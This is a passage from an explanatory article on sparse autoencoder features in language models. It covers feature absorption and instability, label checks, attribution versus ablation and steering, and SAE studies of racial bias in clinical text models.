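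The sparsity rule encourages this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" has direction p and "short" has direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles, and that the activation vector for "short" is p + c. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1. An SAE whose "short" feature points along (p + c)/√2 needs only that feature, at strength √2. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the second reduces an L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41 and an L0 penalty from 2 to 1, and takes up one place in a TopK list instead of two. The second SAE achieves this only if its "starts with S" feature is off whenever the word is "short".

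Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They trained a four-feature SAE on vectors made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when the directions appeared independently, but when one direction appeared only together with a second, more general one, the general feature stopped firing on those cases. The same thing could happen with any concept that has subtypes. For example, a general gender feature might not fire on the word "nurse" if the "nurse" feature carried part of the gender direction.

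They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more frequent in wider SAEs and in those that allowed fewer active features. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. They measured absorption only for first-letter features, so the rate for concepts such as deception or race is unknown.

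An inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is missing, even when the feature's label has a high score. To support a claim that the concept is absent, a researcher can test whether the feature fires on examples known to contain it, and look for more specific features that fire on the examples it misses.

### Would another training run find the same feature?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether an SAE finds a fixed set of features in the model in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted two paired features as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions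 and between their decoder directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features by this standard. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of features with a counterpart rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

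Overlap fell when the researchers made the SAE wider or allowed more active features, and rose when they trained it longer. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier work with smaller ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. The instability therefore comes partly from popular design choices, though it appeared in all three language models the researchers tested.

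A good label does not guarantee that a feature is reproducible. Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features also had labels that scored very well. One had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865, but its closest available partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The feature may well pick out a real pattern in the text, but a researcher who used the second SAE would not have seen it and might have described the same response differently.

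Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less pessimistic interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across several models, layers and SAE designs, they estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters.

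They also used artificial data to show how unstable features can reflect something stable. If a model stores related information in a plane, many different pairs of directions can describe that plane, so two SAEs may both find it without sharing any features. The group of features is then reproducible, but the individual labels are partly an accident of training.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that stable features mattered less than unstable ones in the models it examined that had one dominant direction. Anyone who relies on a particular feature should check that feature's stability rather than infer it from an average.

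### Good labels from random networks

Features can have clear labels even when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version kept the model's starting weights, and others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

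The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one. As another control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure.

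A random network still gives the word "cat" much the same vector whenever it appears, so an SAE can learn a "cat" feature and a labelling model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, later-layer features mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens.

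A high-scoring label such as "the word percent" is therefore almost no evidence of what the model has learned. A feature that fires on the same idea in different words and languages, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, is better evidence, because a random network has no obvious way to connect the different wordings.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used real language models and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder directions. In the third, they let the decoder directions move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They tested the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report these scores for the baselines and for fully trained SAEs:

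| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that an SAE can get a high label score without learning its directions freely, so the score is poor evidence that those directions are the model's own. They do not show that a random SAE is as good as a trained one. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines learns something, and even a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length in new, learned directions. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels for an SAE with no training scored only 0.55 on fuzzing.

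Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from known directions. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, and each SAE was given the correct number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

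### The case that some features are stable

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, expect SAEs to find common directions first. They begin with a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M "atoms". They prove that this set is unique in a strong sense if the atoms are distinct enough and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of them. No other set can describe all the vectors using fewer than K active features each, and any set smaller than M must use at least 2K active features for some vectors.

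They then ask what an SAE learns when it has room for only m features, fewer than the number of atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common. They prove that a well-trained SAE with a suitable number of active features recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. A larger SAE has a smaller T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms while still covering the common ones. This fits one part of Korznikov and colleagues' result on artificial data, in which the SAEs recovered mainly the most common directions. Limited room cannot explain why they missed so many others, though, because each SAE had as many features as there were true directions.

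The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its width, m, so making the SAE four times as wide only doubles that number. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than guaranteed.

To test the theory, they trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They used the same similarity threshold as Paulo and Belrose, 0.7, but compared only decoder directions. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the shared percentage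 was usually close to zero and never above 15%.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting should return in much larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues show this for inputs that begin with "a". The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning that activated the best general "a" feature:

| SAE size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
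| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, the SAE had mixed the general "a" direction into separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", much as feature 1085 had absorbed the "S" direction. The gap disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones. They suggest that overly tight sparsity limits may be the main cause of splitting.

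Chanin and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma's residual stream, where wider SAEs had more absorption and adjusting the width or sparsity did not seem to be enough to fix it. The two findings may be compatible, since Gemma's SAEs could still be at the middle stage. But Peng and colleagues have not tested residual streams, which have a separate vector for each token and are where most people who analyse responses use SAEs. Allowing more active features also has drawbacks. Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced the overlap in features between training runs, and Huang and colleagues found that it made rare features less likely to stay active when the text was paraphrased.

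Both sides agree that common features are more dependable than rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that the most common features were the most likely to persist in larger SAEs. In Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, features that fired on at least half of the texts survived paraphrasing more than 95% of the time. But the features that get the most attention in an audit, such as those for deception or a particular ethnic group, are often rare.

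### Describing a feature by its weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) also describes features without example texts, using the weights of the SAE and the language model. It compares a feature's encoder direction with the vector the model assigns to each input token to find which tokens should switch the feature on. It then compares the feature's decoder direction with the weights that turn the final vector into scores for the next token, to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

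Liu and Deng count a feature as having a clear token meaning if its ten highest-ranked tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its influence is concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B pass the decoder test. They set each cut-off at the median of one layer, and this choice affects the exact percentages more than the pattern across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder test works best in the early layers, while the decoder test identifies almost no features there and more than half in the last layer.

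They checked the predictions by removing features while the model ran. They paired each feature that had a clear token meaning with a comparison feature that had none but fired at the same position, and matched the size of the two changes. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on layer and model, removing the feature with a clear meaning changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the comparison feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

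This method is useful for features that ordinary labels describe badly. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern in common, and its detection score was only 0.6. A low detection score may therefore mean that the label describes the feature's inputs when its effect on the output would be easier to describe.

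The weights give no clear word list for the other three-quarters of Gemma's features. Some of these may represent concepts that do not correspond to particular tokens, and others may influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Interpreting these features still requires example texts, and a short label may never be adequate.

### Checking a label before using it

For a feature that matters to a conclusion, a researcher can do the following:

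1. Collect about 20 random passages, from the same kind of text as the response, that activate the feature about as strongly as the response does. Count how many fit the label. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
2. Write near misses. For the "Gender bias awareness" feature in Claude, these could include a discussion of bias against older workers, a neutral sentence about women in engineering, and a sexist decision that never mentions bias. The feature's response to each would help show whether it tracks the topic of gender, the discussion of bias or biased judgement.
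3. If the feature is inactive, test it on passages that certainly contain the concept. Inspect the other features that fire on any it misses, especially those with similar decoder directions.
4. Run the same passages through another SAE for that layer, such as one of a different width, and see whether a feature with a similar direction fires in the same places.
5. Look up the tokens that the feature promotes, which Neuronpedia displays for many SAEs, and see whether they agree with the label.

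If the checks contradict the label, the researcher should write a new one from the passages collected in the first step and test it on passages not used to write it.

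## Does an active feature explain the answer?

Suppose a loan assistant denies an application, and a feature with a well-tested label, such as "unemployment", fires just before the word "denied". The label describes what the feature responds to, but whether the feature contributed to the denial is a separate question. Researchers use several kinds of evidence to answer it:

| Evidence | What follows | What does not follow |
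|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on the response | The activation vector contained something that the encoder reads as this feature | That any later layer used it |
| It fires more on bad answers than on good ones | It helps predict which answers are bad | That it makes them bad |
| Attribution says it raised the output's probability | It was active, and weakening it slightly would have made the output less likely | That removing it altogether would have the estimated effect |
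| Ablating it changes the output | The output depended on it in this context | That it was the only cause, or that its label explains its effect |
| Steering with it produces the behaviour | Raising it that far is enough to produce the behaviour | That it produced the behaviour in the original response |

Each row of the table, down to ablation, gives better evidence than the row above that the feature caused the answer. Steering is an exception because it tests what effects a feature can have, rather than whether it caused this answer.

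### Correlation with bad answers

A feature can fire more on bad answers without causing them. Hard questions may both cause wrong answers and activate a feature for uncertainty. A feature that fires on the response's own tokens may be responding to a mistake the model has already written. A feature labelled with a harmful act may even make the model less likely to perform that act.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, warn that the features whose activations differ most between two models may not cause the behaviour being studied, so they instead estimate effects on pairs of good and bad completions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds a similar problem within a single model. Across several tasks and steering methods, the features most correlated with a behaviour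 were not the best set for steering it. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so ranking features by correlation probably misses some useful ones that split off from the top features.

### Measuring a feature's effect

Let m be a number calculated from the model's output. For the loan, it could be the log-probability of "denied" minus the log-probability of "approved". A difference is useful because many features, such as those for English grammar, affect both words about equally and so cancel out. The indirect effect of feature i is the part of m that disappears when the researcher switches the feature off:

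IEᵢ = m(x) − m(x | do(fᵢ = 0))

The "do" means that the researcher sets the feature to zero, leaves everything earlier in the model unchanged and lets the model recompute everything later. The effect is called indirect because it runs from the prompt to the output through the feature. Shan and Mueller (2025) use this definition in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, a study of demographic bias.

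In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues use the opposite sign and often compare two prompts instead of setting the feature to zero. For example, they run a small model on "The teacher" and "The teachers", replace a feature's value on one prompt with its value on the other, and measure how much the probability of "are" relative to "is" changes.

The activation vector can be written as x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + ε, where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, b is the decoder's bias and ε is the reconstruction error. To remove a feature, the researcher subtracts fᵢdᵢ from x and leaves the rest unchanged, including the error. If the researcher used the reconstructed vector x̂ instead, which omits ε, the output would change even before any feature was removed.

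Exact measurement takes a separate run for each active feature at each token. An SAE with 64 active features per token would need 64,000 runs for one layer of a 1,000-token response. Researchers therefore usually start with an estimate. If g is the gradient of m with respect to x, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(x − fᵢdᵢ) ≈ m(x) − fᵢ(g · dᵢ)

and so

IEᵢ ≈ fᵢ(g · dᵢ).

A feature's attribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient along its direction. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient g, and a dot product with g then gives each feature's attribution.

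### Equal firing, opposite effects

In the earlier worked example, the activation vector was (2, 1, −0.5), and features 1 and 3 both fired at 1.5. Suppose that the gradient is (0.5, −1, 2):

| | Activation | Gradient along its direction | Contribution to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −1.0 |
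| Total | | | −1.0 |

The error was (−0.4, −0.2, −0.5), so its contribution is −0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −1.0. The total matches the dot product of the gradient with the original vector.

A list of active features would show features 1 and 3 as equally important, although one raised m and the other lowered it by the same amount. The entire net effect comes from the error, the part of the vector that the encoder did not capture. Someone who ignored it would conclude that this vector had no net influence on the answer.

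Real SAEs can have the same problem. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The SAEs' errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues therefore calculate an attribution for the error as well. If it is large compared with the features' attributions, the feature list is a poor explanation of the output.

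Feature 4 has the largest gradient, so adding it would raise m the most, but it contributed nothing because it was inactive. More generally, according to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the gradient identifies features that could cause a completion, while attribution estimates which ones did. They therefore think attribution works best on text that the model wrote.

Attribution also depends on which baseline the researcher compares the feature's activation with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the average activation over many prompts instead of zero. If feature 1 averaged 1.3 on ordinary text, its contribution would fall from 0.75 to (1.5 − 1.3) × 0.5 = 0.1. This baseline is useful when the researcher wants to know what was unusual about a response.

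Another method bypasses the encoder and measures how far the whole vector extends along each feature's direction. With a baseline of zero, feature 4 would get a contribution of −0.5 × 2 = −1.0, although it never fired. This recovers the effect that the encoder missed, but it counts overlapping directions more than once, so the four features' contributions would add up to −2.0 instead of −1.0.

### When the estimate fails

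The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same while the feature is removed. Suppose that m is a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and that a feature raises the score s from 0 to 6. The feature actually raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.998. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated effect is only 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Measuring log-probabilities or scores avoids this flat region, but there are others inside the model.

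Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient at several strengths between zero and the feature's actual value:

IEᵢ ≈ fᵢ × (1/N) Σₖ g(kfᵢ/N) · dᵢ, for k = 0, …, N − 1

Here g(kfᵢ/N) is the gradient when the feature has k/N of its actual strength. With ten steps, the number that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in this example is 0.57, and the true effect is 0.50. If only this feature varies, the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of steps increases.

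*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies flat regions and cancellation as two common reasons that attribution misses real causes. As an example of cancellation, suppose a component raises m by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If attribution overestimates this reduction by 10%, the estimated total effect is 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Attribution error varies widely. Marks and colleagues found that attribution was generally accurate for SAE features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) tested connections between model components and found that attribution estimates only weakly matched the effects of actual interventions (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them about twofold.

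In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, mainly for attention heads and neurons. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds when a component is changed, so a correction based only on the component's own activation function doesn't help.

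Their alternative is to calculate the next term of the Taylor expansion and divide it by the first-order estimate. A ratio above 0.3 marks the estimate as suspect. In one model, this rule caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. In the probability example above, the ratio is about 3, so the rule correctly flags the estimate, but adding the extra term raises it only from 0.015 to 0.059. On factual questions, even Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction left errors of 32–64%.

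Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by attribution, then intervening on the highest-ranked ones to check them. This removes false positives but misses causes that attribution ranked low. To look for those, they intervene on random groups of the remaining components.

### Features that track the input and features that change the output

Which inputs activate a feature depends on its encoder direction, while its effect on the output depends on its decoder direction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured the two separately in Gemma 2.

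Each feature gets an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of those tokens. The output score is the increase in probability of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions when the feature is raised sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

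Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and this pattern reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both. For example, a layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Raising it moderately had no visible effect, but raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it to a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences that mentioned hair.

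A researcher may therefore learn little more from an early-layer feature than which words were in the prompt. But a feature with a low output score may still have had an effect, because the score measures only an increase in the feature's own tokens. The "primary" feature, for instance, did affect the next word. Middle-layer features scored low on both measures, and Liu and Deng found that features in these layers interact most strongly with the next layer's attention. Such a feature can change which earlier tokens the model uses without promoting any recognisable word.

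The output score is more useful for choosing features to steer with. Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold over the published results of a standard benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the benchmark score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter.

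### What ablation can miss

Ablation tests whether this response needed the feature, but removing a feature that matters can leave the output unchanged. Suppose the loan assistant denies an application if either a feature for unemployment or a feature for low income is active. When both are active, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both might reverse the decision. Splitting and absorption make such overlaps likely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also mention that the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or that a normally inactive backup component may take over. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore also try ablating related features as a group.

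That paper is mainly about the opposite error, in which an intervention works by opening a pathway that the model was not using. It concerns patches that replace one direction of an activation vector with its value from another input. Its example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

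Suppose we patch the direction halfway between the first two units from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. The patch activates the second unit because the first unit differs between the runs, although neither unit affected the output in the original run.

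Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to a shop, and John handed something to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They searched an MLP layer for a direction that encoded the order of the names, then patched it from a sentence with the names in the other order. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that didn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name.

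In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. Without the part that cannot affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a correct answer. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components contribute to an answer.

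The reply shows that a large drop on this check does not prove an illusion. But a successful patch can still work through a unit that was inactive in the original run. Patching the whole component exposed the mismatch in GPT-2, so it is a useful extra test.

Most SAEs are less exposed to this problem because they read the residual stream, through which everything that earlier layers computed at a token must pass. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching one direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 141%, so the model preferred the other name on average. Patching the direction without its apparently unconnected part reduced the preference by 128%, and patching the whole vector reduced it by 124%. SAE training also doesn't search for directions that change a chosen output. But a researcher who tests thousands of features and reports the most effective one is doing some of that searching,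 and should confirm the result on new prompts.

### Steering and strength

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment with Claude shows what a feature can do at ten times its normal maximum, but not that the feature at its natural strength caused any particular answer about San Francisco. At extreme values, the activation vector may be unlike any the model produced during training, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would.

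To test whether a feature explains a particular answer, a researcher can lower it from its actual value to a typical one and see whether the answer changes. This is a better test than raising the feature. If a researcher does raise it, trying several strengths within its natural range shows whether the behaviour appears there or only far above that range.

Comparing two interventions also requires deciding what counts as equal strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that this decision can change the conclusion. They patched a fixed group of features from one sentence into another that called for a different verb form, such as "are" instead of "is". They calculated the features' strengths once with the SAE's encoder and once with a least-squares fit to the same vector, then tested whether the two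 resulting patches had the same effect.

The encoder's patch switched Llama-3.1-8B to the other verb on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers scaled the alternative patch to the same total length, it failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one other. When they instead scaled it to change the model's overall next-word probabilities by the same amount as the encoder's patch, it matched that patch on all 304 inputs.

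No single rule was best in every case. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the patches' lengths separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Zhang and colleagues also caution that agreement between two patches does not show that either reflects the model's own mechanism. A claim that one feature has a stronger effect than another should therefore state whether the comparison held constant the size of the change or its overall effect on the output.

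### Tracing effects across layers

An attribution at one layer does not show where a feature's activation came from or how it reached the output. Marks and colleagues address this by building a sparse feature circuit, a graph of the features that influence an output and the connections between them.

They attach SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each feature and each reconstruction error at each token becomes a node. They estimate every node's effect on m and keep the nodes whose effect is above a threshold. They then estimate each connection's effect on m by multiplying three quantities: the change in the earlier node, the gradient of the later node with respect to the earlier one, and the gradient of m with respect to the later node.

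To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance above that baseline. They also remove the circuit from the full model, which should destroy the performance if the circuit is complete.

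"Sparse Feature Circuits" examined how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. In a circuit made of features, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect whether the subject is singular and others detect the start of the clause "that the managers like". Attention then carries the subject's number to the end of that clause, where other features make the matching verb form more likely. A list of active features would have included many of these without showing how they combine to produce the verb.

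The researchers used a stricter threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, but its 86 nodes have a faithfulness of 0.21, which is far from a complete explanation. The larger circuits explain more but include reconstruction errors, which have no label. These results also come from short template sentences that test one grammatical rule, where the output to measure is easy to choose. For a long answer, the researcher must first decide which words to explain and what the model could have written instead.

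## Can features reveal a model's reliance on race, gender or religion?

The usual way to test a model for bias is to change only the group named in the prompt and compare the answers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score and loan, but one had a typically white American name and the other a typically Black American name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, and only 22 pairs got different decisions.

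*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, cites tests in which other models recommended better treatment for white patients than for Black patients with identical clinical information.

A swap test measures the model's answer directly, but it covers only the groups and wordings that the tester thought of, and it does not show how the model got from the group to the answer. It also works poorly when a text reveals race indirectly, because changing one word leaves the other clues in place. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models can infer a patient's race from clinical notes that no longer mention it.

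Reading features might fill these gaps. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Hiba Ahsan said that when the autoencoder detects a race feature, this shows that race is "being factored in and it's informing the output". Her study of hospital notes, described earlier, supports only part of this claim.

### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace trained a logistic regression to predict a patient's race from each feature's highest activation in the patient's discharge summary. The patients were adults who had reported their race as white or Black. The training included a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and the researchers looked at the features with the largest weights. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the classifier had to rely mostly on other clues.

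The top feature in both Gemma 2 models was for African-American identity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. AUROC is the probability that the feature is stronger in a randomly chosen Black patient's note than in a randomly chosen white patient's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0.63, the feature ranks more than a third of such pairs wrongly, though Ahsan and Wallace call the correlation strong. The next four features in the smaller model were labelled as relating to medication, diagnoses, dementia and medical professionals, so a feature can help to predict race without being about race.

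The African-American feature fired on the words "African-American" and "black", as expected. It also fired on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. Other triggers were cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and an altercation with the police. The researchers found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the pattern is not unique to Gemma.

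### Steering with the race feature

To find out whether the feature could affect answers, Ahsan and Wallace added it to the model's activation vectors while the model read 500 short summaries of hospital stays. The prompt asked for the patient's race, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and the reasons. They ran the same test with features for white identity:

| Model | Feature added | Change in the share of "Yes" answers | Share of answers that named the intended race |
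|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | African-American | +0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | African-American | +0.80 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +0.09 | 1.00 |

In one example, the smaller model first wrote that the note did not mention race and answered "No". After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American, answered "Yes", and cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. The researchers searched the written reasoning (chain of thought) in all the steered answers for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. This is the study's best argument for looking inside the model, because the reasoning left out what the researchers knew they had changed.

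The size of the effect is less certain. Using 100 other summaries, the researchers chose the steering strength with the highest share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. This favoured strengths that produced predictions of belligerence. The feature also fires on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so adding it may have introduced the concept of violence as well as race.

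The white features are an imperfect control because they came from later layers. In the middle layer, the researchers found only features that fired on any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

### When the note states the patient's race

Ahsan and Wallace then tried more realistic tasks, in which they wrote the patient's race into the prompt and did not steer the model. In three, the model read a hospital summary and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids (benign growths in the womb). They left out summaries that already discussed the condition. The fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain medication.

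They measured the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", and defined the racial gap as this difference for the Black version of a case minus the difference for the white version. They then set the race features to zero:

| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Change in the Yes–No difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
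| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant, so race affected the answers, but the effect was small in most tasks. If the white version of a case had a 50% chance of "Yes", a gap of 0.15 would give the Black version 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would give it 62%. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

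The race features accounted for little of this. The researchers selected seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, using labels they had rewritten for clinical text. According to attribution, none of them shifted the Yes–No difference by more than about 0.07.

The percentages in the last column are hard to interpret because most of the Yes–No difference is unrelated to race. If that difference were 5 and the racial gap 0.15, removing the whole gap would change the difference by only 3%. The change in the gap itself is more informative. Ablation reduced the gap by 0.05 (about a tenth) for fibroids and 0.03 (about a sixth) for gestational hypertension, and had no effect on it for the other three conditions. Ablating race features in five consecutive layers did not noticeably increase the effect on the Yes–No difference.

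A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although on cocaine abuse it over-corrected and made "Yes" more likely for white patients.

Ablation did better on a more contrived task, in which the model had to invent a patient with a given condition and state the patient's race. The researchers generated 500 patients for each condition and counted the share who were Black:

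| Condition and model | No intervention | African-American feature ablated | Instruction to avoid stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

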